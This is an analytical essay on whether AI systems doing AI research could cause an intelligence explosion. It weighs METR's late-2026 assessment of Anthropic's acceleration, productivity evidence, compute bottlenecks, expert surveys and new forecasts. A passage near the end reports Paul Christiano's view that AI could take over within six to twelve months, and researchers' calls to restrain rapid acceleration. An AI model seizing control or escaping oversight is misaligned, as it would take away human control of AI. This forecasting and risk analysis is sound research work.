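If a company earns 80 cents a year from each dollar's worth of chips and spends three-quarters of that on more chips, its stock of chips grows 60% a year, ignoring wear. If a better model doubles what each chip earns, growth rises to 120% a year. Growth is exponential if revenue per dollar of chips stays constant. The growth rate itself rises as long as that revenue keeps increasing, either because the AI does more valuable work or because chips get cheaper.

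Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In 2025 Epoch had assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute would grow 2.2-fold a year. It argued that growth would slow further because each tenfold increase would add about a year to lead times, though a later passage in the same article suggests eight months. By that reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030, because investors would wait for the returns on one expansion before paying for the next. The slowdown hasn't shown up in either company's spending so far, though neither has reached the scale at which building new factories becomes the constraint.

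One company can also grow faster than the industry by taking chips that others would have used. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would go from a quarter of the total to all of it in about three years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip factories' output. Competition for chips could raise prices well before then, and part of the companies' revenue would then go toward outbidding others for a larger share instead of adding to the world's computing power.

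Some of the money for new computing capacity comes from outside AI. Epoch expected the largest cloud companies' capital spending to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to fund the excess from savings, borrowing or new investors, and that funding can stop if AI revenue disappoints.

The size of the economy would eventually limit the loop. Epoch puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If that spending grew 1.7-fold a year, the rate that chip prices and sales now imply, it would reach $10 trillion, close to a tenth of the world's current output, in just over four years. Spending could keep growing at that rate for much longer only if AI made the rest of the economy grow far faster than it ever has.

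## What has been observed inside AI companies

Only people with access to an AI company can measure how much of its research AI now does; figures on chips and spending don't show it. Until late 2026, nearly all the measurements came from the companies themselves. In November 2026, METR published the most thorough outside check so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR thinks that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before and that most of the acceleration comes from using AI in research.

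### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, records of training compute, and figures for how efficiently it trains and runs models. METR also saw headcounts, the amount of code employees wrote, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. METR interviewed about 15 employees, but the interviews excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information METR had asked for.

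In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the public version at length, says the analysis of bottlenecks is among the missing parts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state that they depended on redacted evidence. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

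Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic also had a financial interest in what the report revealed, because it was planning to sell shares to the public that month, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

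### How METR computed the rate

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend on METR's graph as about 29 points a year, so the earlier trend must have been about 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

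Naam quotes a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that a five-point rise on Epoch's index corresponds to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If Anthropic's index has a similar scale, the earlier trend corresponds to a doubling every four months and the recent trend to a doubling every two months.

The estimate relies partly on three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document that came with the model, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models.

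Claude Mythos belongs to a larger class of model than the Opus models before it, so the public scores could reflect a single jump from the move to that class, followed by progress at the old pace. thezvi thinks the unreleased models rule this out, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration still fits well. In dprkay's version, the trend after the jump is 1.63 times as steep as before.

Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR includes models from other companies, the figure is 1.4, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. METR's possible explanations for this lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

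Overall, most of the METR staff on the project estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. One year of faster progress is too short to show whether the growth rate is higher but steady or will keep rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, as an intelligence explosion would require, but two or three recent data points are weak evidence.

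### Whether AI caused the acceleration

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but is substantially uncertain about this. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

Its researchers had reason to find such an acceleration surprising. If software and compute used to contribute equally to progress, and compute growth hasn't changed, then software must be improving 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. If algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both used to triple each year, the returns to research are 1, and sustaining the new pace would require research inputs to grow 3<sup>2.8</sup>-fold a year, or about 22-fold. Growth in staff and chips supplies only the usual threefold, so AI would have to multiply research effort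 about sevenfold every year.

That is a large acceleration to get from assistants that still need supervision. Either AI is helping enormously, the returns to research are well above 1, or part of the acceleration is a one-time gain from something else.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that the one-time gain might have come from a training method that reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training models to reason at length. Few people credited coding agents, which were then too weak to help much. Anthropic's models didn't begin improving about twice as fast until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect the industry's best models to be improving four times as fast as before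 2024, and they aren't.

Epoch AI provides some support for the first part of this argument. On three measures of capability, it found that reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. At about the same time, companies also began using more compute for each answer and more reinforcement learning, so Epoch can't separate the causes. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure.

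METR's explanation also has a gap. Anthropic released a model with a reasoning mode in February 2025, eight months before its acceleration, so the explanation works only if Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training well after that first model. Internal records that METR had access to might settle this, but readers of the public report can't see them. The acceleration is therefore better supported than METR's explanation of it.

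If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at about its new pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause of the speedup, progress should speed up again as the assistants improve, unless discoveries become harder at the same rate.

### What employees report

In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is different from the pace of the whole company.

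AI can speed up coding far more than it speeds up a team's work as a whole. Suppose a team spends a third of its time writing code, a third waiting for experiments and a third deciding what to try next. If coding becomes 12 times as fast and nothing else changes, the team works only 1.4 times as fast.

An earlier claim that Mythos had made Anthropic's engineers four times as productive met similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a strict version of the claim, in which Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff instead worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The article calls this very unlikely. An employee could honestly report a fourfold gain but mean something much weaker, such as finishing a particular program in a quarter of the time.

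Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's impression of their own productivity. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The argument depends on the code being as useful per line as before and no longer than it needs to be.

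If code and everything else contribute equally to research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or 2.8, even if nothing else increases. If code and other work must grow in fixed proportion, a company has no use for eight times as much code unless it also does eight times as much of everything else. If extra code can fully replace other work, the code alone is worth four times the old output, because code used to supply half of it. But AI systems may write long-winded code, or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and in that case the extra code doesn't imply even a twofold gain. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

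A randomised trial avoids most of these problems. METR ran one with experienced open-source developers in early 2025 and found that AI tools made them about 20% slower. It started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged the results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, so the trial probably missed the people who benefit most and underestimated the speed-up. The trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, and its records of working time became unreliable when developers ran several agents at once.

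### Anthropic's own risk reports

Anthropic also publishes reports on whether faster AI research could become dangerous. In May 2026, METR reviewed the February edition and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey had problems and the argument left out the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI takes it over completely.

METR had more access when it examined the August edition, and read both the public and private versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. It said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports.

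Later documents gave higher numbers. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. The Haiku card then put it at 1.7 times. These estimates are close to METR's, although METR and Anthropic used overlapping data and similar methods, so Anthropic wasn't hiding the acceleration by then. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research.

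Anthropic's standing under its own policy is less clear. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that a company report on the speed of progress would address this within weeks.

### How much research AI does by itself

In September 2026, Anthropic said the share of its AI research led by Claude had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads when it does most of the work and people supervise. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so errors in how a model judges its own contribution could affect the result. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the research tasks but completed none autonomously.

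These shares don't translate directly into a speed-up. If the 26% that Claude leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, employees could work 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also halved the time needed for another 64%, they could work 2.4 times as fast. Both cases are consistent with the published ratings, but even the second would not double the pace of progress if the company had to wait for experiments.

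OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI also published data on how often its agents complete research tasks without help. Naam notes that they succeeded only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They could handle tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes with an 80% success rate. The July result was similar to the average for January to July.

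Naam estimates from Epoch's benchmark index that GPT-5.6 Sol should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 11 hours. The gap is too large to ignore, even though the comparison is rough because, as Naam acknowledges, the tasks differ.

If an agent succeeds at each short task 86% of the time and one failure ruins the project, it completes a ten-task project 22% of the time and a twenty-task project 5% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some mistakes, but people still have to catch the others.

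OpenAI's figures are consistent with METR's, because an agent that needs help can still save time. If an agent does eight hours of work and a researcher spends ten minutes correcting it, OpenAI's measure counts the task as needing intervention, but the researcher has saved most of a day. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The pace of research can therefore double without an AI that can do research alone, and a doubling doesn't show that such an AI is close.

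### Where the compute goes

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute that would stop progress over the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data, so it isn't confident in this conclusion.

Even if METR is right, its finding concerns a company whose spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, so METR could not have observed what happens when the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips does not. The finding does weaken the prediction that a shortage of experiments would prevent AI from speeding up research at all.

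How companies divide their compute gives some indication of which resource is scarce. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Experiments are valuable, and a much larger AI workforce would soon compete for the compute to run them.

But a company with a large budget for experiments can also gain by choosing them better. If half of the experiments teach researchers nothing, an AI that runs only the useful ones can double what the company learns from the same chips. If nine-tenths teach them nothing, it can learn ten times as much. So how much this limit matters depends on how much compute people currently waste, which the total used for experiments doesn't show.

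The use of compute for AI agents is harder to reconcile with a strict compute limit. OpenAI says the share of its research compute that runs internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it may now be anything from a tiny fraction to most of the total. Chips that run agents can't run experiments at the same time, so OpenAI must have expected the extra thinking and coding to be worth more than the experiments it gave up.

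In the constant-elasticity formula, when one input gets cheaper, its share of spending rises only if it substitutes easily for the other, meaning the elasticity of substitution is above 1. AI thinking has become much cheaper, and its share of compute has risen. At first sight, this suggests an elasticity above 1, which would mean no compute limit.

However, agents also became able to do work they couldn't do before, which would raise spending on them whatever the elasticity. They may also replace hours of human coding without changing the number of experiments. The trend would be more informative if it continued after agents were doing most of the companies' coding. If the share levelled off at, say, 20% while agents kept getting better and cheaper, that would suggest companies had run short of experiments for the agents to work on.

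### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Naam returned to the intelligence explosion in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion. He accepted that AI already helps improve itself and expected it to progress extremely fast compared with other technologies. But he calculated from the data then available that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He added that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

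METR's results can be put on a similar scale. Let *G* be the amount of further progress that one point of progress causes by making AI a better researcher. Ten points from other causes then lead to 10*G* more, those lead to 10*G*<sup>2</sup>, and so on, for a total of

10 + 10*G* + 10*G*<sup>2</sup> + … = 10 / (1 − *G*)

If *G* is 0.5, the ten points become 20. If *G* is 1, the sum is infinite and the loop sustains itself. A loop that is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself has a *G* of 0.1 to 0.2.

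When progress has settled into a steady pace, *G* is AI's share of all current progress. METR's main estimate is a pace of 1.9, where 1 is the old pace. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, it contributes 0.72, so *G* is 0.72/1.9, or about 0.38. The other estimates give:

| METR's analysis | Pace relative to before | *G* if AI caused 80% of the acceleration | How many times stronger the loop would have to be |
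|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative | 1.1 | 0.07 | 14 |
| Models from all companies | 1.4 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| Highest alternative | 2.9 | 0.52 | 1.9 |

If METR's main estimate is right, Naam understated the loop's strength by a factor of about two to four. His range would correspond to a pace only about 1.14 to 1.33 times the old one. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues' threshold and the productivity gains they consider imply a *G* of about 0.3 to 0.6.

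But his range could be right if METR is wrong about the cause. If reasoning training and other one-time changes caused most of the acceleration and AI caused only 30% of it, *G* would be 0.14 even at a pace of 1.9, and the loop would have to be seven times stronger. So nostalgebraist's objection matters as much to this calculation as the choice of benchmark analysis does.

The calculation also can't detect a loop that already sustains itself, because it assumes a steady pace and because AI's share of progress can never exceed 100%. The true *G* is higher than the table suggests if AI's effect on research is still building up, and lower if useful coding agents brought a burst of easy improvements that will soon run out.

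METR's data count against Naam's estimate of the self-improvement loop's strength more than against his doubts about AI's autonomy. Naam divides AI self-improvement into five types, from raising the productivity of human researchers to a runaway loop, and saw real progress only on the first two. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. OpenAI's agents also showed no clear improvement between January and July in the length of research task they could handle reliably, though METR's evidence comes from a different company and includes newer models.

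Naam also argues that benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. The newsletter Understanding AI makes the same criticism, adding that benchmark tasks are usually well defined and self-contained, unlike much of what people do at work. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, and limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. Another reason it gives is that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

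Checkable tasks are still a large part of AI research. Anyone can measure whether a training program runs faster or a new method lowers a model's loss, and Naam himself expects superhuman AI in fields where a computer can verify the results. It is much harder to test whether someone chose the right expensive experiment to run. If AI improves twice as fast at checkable tasks but no faster at choosing experiments, the people who choose them will increasingly hold up the rest of the research. METR also gives a reason to expect the opposite error, since growth in Anthropic's index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became in practice.

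## Forecasts and surveys

Nobody has observed millions of AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips, so any estimate of the probability of an intelligence explosion is partly a judgement. Experts' judgements are weak evidence because they mostly start from the same trends and models as everyone else's. But people who do AI research also know things that no dataset records, such as how often they learn anything from an experiment.

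### What AI researchers answered

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording of its question on an intelligence explosion, which 299 of them answered. It starts from a condition, "If AI systems do nearly all research and development". In that case, better AI "will accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI". Within five years, this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents judged how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

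| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that 53% of respondents thought an explosion at least 50% likely. That figure combines the top three answer ranges, but the lowest of those starts at 41%. Taking the midpoint of each range gives an average estimate of about 44%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conclude in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the median participant didn't expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial chance.

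The question is also about technology in general. Someone who expects AI software to improve a thousandfold in a year, while laboratories and factories lag behind, should answer "unlikely". The answers are therefore weak evidence about the software loop, and the question doesn't mention compute.

Other respondents estimated what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median estimate was a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up in technology, for example tenfold, within two years and an 80% chance within thirty. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

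These median estimates of what would follow the arrival of machines that can do every task have hardly changed since 2016. But between 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT came out, the date by which respondents gave such machines even odds of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047.

Even the dates depend heavily on wording. In 2023, respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave 2116 when asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a similar gap in the next round, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents gave 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The article covers dates, risks and the preferred pace of progress, but has no new figure for the intelligence explosion question. People at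 frontier AI companies see the most of AI doing research, but Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few of them, since these companies publish less than they used to.

Researchers have made large errors in forecasting particular tasks. In 2023, they thought six of 39 tasks would probably take AI more than ten years, and one of the six was solving a famous open problem in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. But researchers haven't always been too cautious. AI Impacts asked about 18 of the tasks in both 2016 and later surveys, and the later respondents expected 15 of them to take longer than the first group had.

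### A threefold acceleration by 2029

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot with a more precise question. They asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight experts in AI or AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Ten superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 8%.

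Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow much faster, so software would have to supply nearly all of the acceleration. If training compute grew fourfold a year between 2018 and 2024 and algorithms became three times as efficient each year, effective compute grew 12-fold a year. Fitting six years of that growth into two would require growth of 12<sup>3</sup>, or about 1,700-fold, a year. If compute still grew fourfold a year, algorithms would have to become more than 400 times as efficient each year, which means their efficiency would have to double about five and a half times as often as before.

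Progress since then has been fast but falls short of this. METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that finding covers one company, about one year and benchmark scores, not effective compute. It also uses a later and possibly faster period as its baseline. If effective compute grew at twice the old pace in the first year of a two-year period, it would have to grow at four times the old pace in the second to meet the threshold. The last eligible period begins at the start of 2027, so this could still happen. A doubling so soon after the pilot makes 8% look low, though it doesn't yet show that 20% was high enough.

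The forecasters also said how certain discoveries would change their forecasts. If AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely move, to 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical. The experts therefore mostly doubted that AI would be able to replace researchers by then, while some superforecasters also doubted that replacing them would cause such a large acceleration.

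The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18% and the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. There were only 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians don't mean much.

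### How much researchers depend on compute

Researchers' opinions about what limits their work could help settle the dispute over bottlenecks. Grace and colleagues asked them how much less AI would have progressed with half as much of any one of five inputs. Respondents thought the falling cost of computing mattered most, ahead of researcher effort, funding, training data and better algorithms.

But the comparison favoured computing. Respondents imagined having half as much of each of the other inputs, whereas for computing they imagined costs falling half as far on a logarithmic scale. If costs had actually fallen 16-fold, the imagined fall would be only fourfold, and researchers would get a quarter of the computing power for the same money. Losing three-quarters of one input should have a larger effect than losing half of another. Answers also varied widely, and suspiciously many were exactly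 0% or 100%.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers. They expected AI systems to progress from assistants to autonomous AI developers, but disagreed widely about what would happen next. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems best at coding and research for internal use. That would leave outsiders with even less evidence than they have now about AI systems improving AI.

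Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, puts the chance that an intelligence explosion from software alone is feasible at roughly 50%, meaning one that raises effective compute more than 500-fold above its trend. He assumes that each year algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient, while research compute has grown fourfold and the useful output of human staff 1.6-fold. His forecast also relies on a guess, based partly on polls, that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work 2.5 times more slowly once they had adapted.

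The last guess determines how much of the research input to credit to compute. Its share is log<sub>10</sub> 2.5, or about 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for labour. The returns to research are then

*r* = ln 3.5 / (0.4 ln 4 + 0.6 ln 1.6) ≈ 1.5

With compute fixed, only labour's share of the input grows, so progress accelerates if 0.6 × *r* is above 1. It comes to 0.9, just short. (Greenblatt's first version came out above the threshold, but a reader found an error in it, and he accepted the correction.)

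This assumes that algorithms twice as efficient let the same chips do twice as much research. They might do more, because better algorithms also make AI more capable. Greenblatt came to think that doubling efficiency might quadruple the work, which would double the result. Repeating the calculation for other slowdowns gives the following, where a value above 1 means an explosion:

| Slowdown with a tenth of the compute | Doubling efficiency doubles AI's work | Doubling efficiency quadruples it |
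|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 3-fold | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 5-fold | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Numbers like these seem to imply roughly even odds. The formula behind them assumes that thinking can replace compute without limit (ρ = 0). If compute limited progress more tightly than that, every figure would be lower once AI labour became abundant. A trial that cut a team's compute to a tenth would measure the most important value in the estimate, which is currently a guess.

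### The forecasts of November 2026

After METR's report on Anthropic, several well-known forecasters said they expected very capable AI sooner. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, had been updating its forecasts since 2025. It forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update changed little. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the November update shortened the project's timelines dramatically. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the project.

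The project's model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. The forecast depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon is assumed to take less additional effective compute than the one before. One reader found that if every doubling takes the same increase, the December 2025 version predicts no automated coder until 2042. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the model moved the median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than the new evidence did.

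Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual, as he defined it. According to Mowshowitz, he now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. Most new data centres and chip designs take longer than that to complete, so the progress he fears would have to come mainly from better software.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes his change of mind in the most detail. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

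Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. AI failed at four-digit addition in 2023 and has since, he says, solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because companies want recipes that improve training, whether or not anyone understands why they work, and such recipes often combine existing ideas. He cites a researcher's argument that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier.

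The example fits Barnett's finding that the Transformer took very little compute to discover. But a computer can check a formal proof with very little computation, whereas checking a training recipe requires training a model. If AI proposes a thousand times as many recipes, somebody has to test them or find a way to rule most of them out without much computation. Patel's analogy therefore works best if small experiments reliably show what will help large models. He also cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use AI most, whose use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. OpenAI evidently values the agents' work, but the spending doesn't show how much faster it makes discoveries.

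These forecasts are far from independent. They appeared within weeks of METR's report. Patel worked on his essay with Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and interviewed Christiano at about the same time. Mowshowitz complains that people should have drawn the same conclusions months earlier from what the companies had already said. If METR's report overstates how much AI caused Anthropic's acceleration, several of the new forecasts are probably too early.

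### The warning from leading researchers

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues carries more institutional weight because its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. According to MK's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026), they consider automated AI research the most likely source of an explosion because AI already contributes to its own improvement and developers can deploy a better system soon after building it. They want governments to require transparent reporting on automated research, find ways to restrain a rapid acceleration and prepare to adapt to one. They acknowledge that the effects are uncertain, partly because new technologies need supply chains.

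The paper mainly claims that a software explosion is possible, which someone who put the chance at 10% could agree with. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote several of Forethought's estimates, so it isn't a separate check on those. The paper is better evidence that senior researchers take the possibility seriously than of how likely an explosion is.

### What sceptics expect to set the pace

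Few sceptics still deny that AI helps with AI research. Naam expects the feedback loop to be too weak for rapid gains, while others expect chips, data or the time needed for physical processes to limit progress.

In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He gives only even odds that such an AI will be doing half of all knowledge work within ten years of its arrival. He calls self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He writes that nobody knows how research behaves with far more talent than compute, so self-improvement could fizzle out or "go vertical". He thinks a worldwide shortage of compute around 2028 could slow progress more than people expect. Progress might also get harder near the top of the human range, where there is less data to learn from.

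The superforecasters in METR's pilot put more weight on physical constraints. They said technical and physical barriers, as well as human intervention, would keep faster AI progress from quickly changing the world's energy use. These are poor reasons to doubt that a software explosion could happen inside an AI company.

Some apparent disagreements are about what words mean. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers, in which 26% said that AI capable of recursive self-improvement already exists and 35% expected it to take between three and 25 years. The definition of recursive self-improvement requires only "reduced" human involvement, which could describe today's coding agents or a laboratory with no people in it.

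| Question | Answers | What the difference is about |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI already improve itself? | Yes for 26% of the researchers in the October poll, in three to 25 years for 35% | Mostly the definition, namely how much people may still help |
| When will machines match people at everything? | 2042 for tasks, 2098 for occupations | Mostly wording |
| Can software progress accelerate on fixed chips? | Even odds for Greenblatt, while Naam thinks the loop is far too weak today | Facts, above all how much research slows down with less compute |
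| Will AI research follow mathematics? | Patel expects it to, while Ord doubts that AI can ask the important questions | Facts about judgement and the cost of testing ideas |
| Would much faster AI progress soon transform society? | Experts in METR's pilot gave far higher odds than superforecasters | Both, since they disagreed about physical barriers and about whether the acceleration implied AGI |
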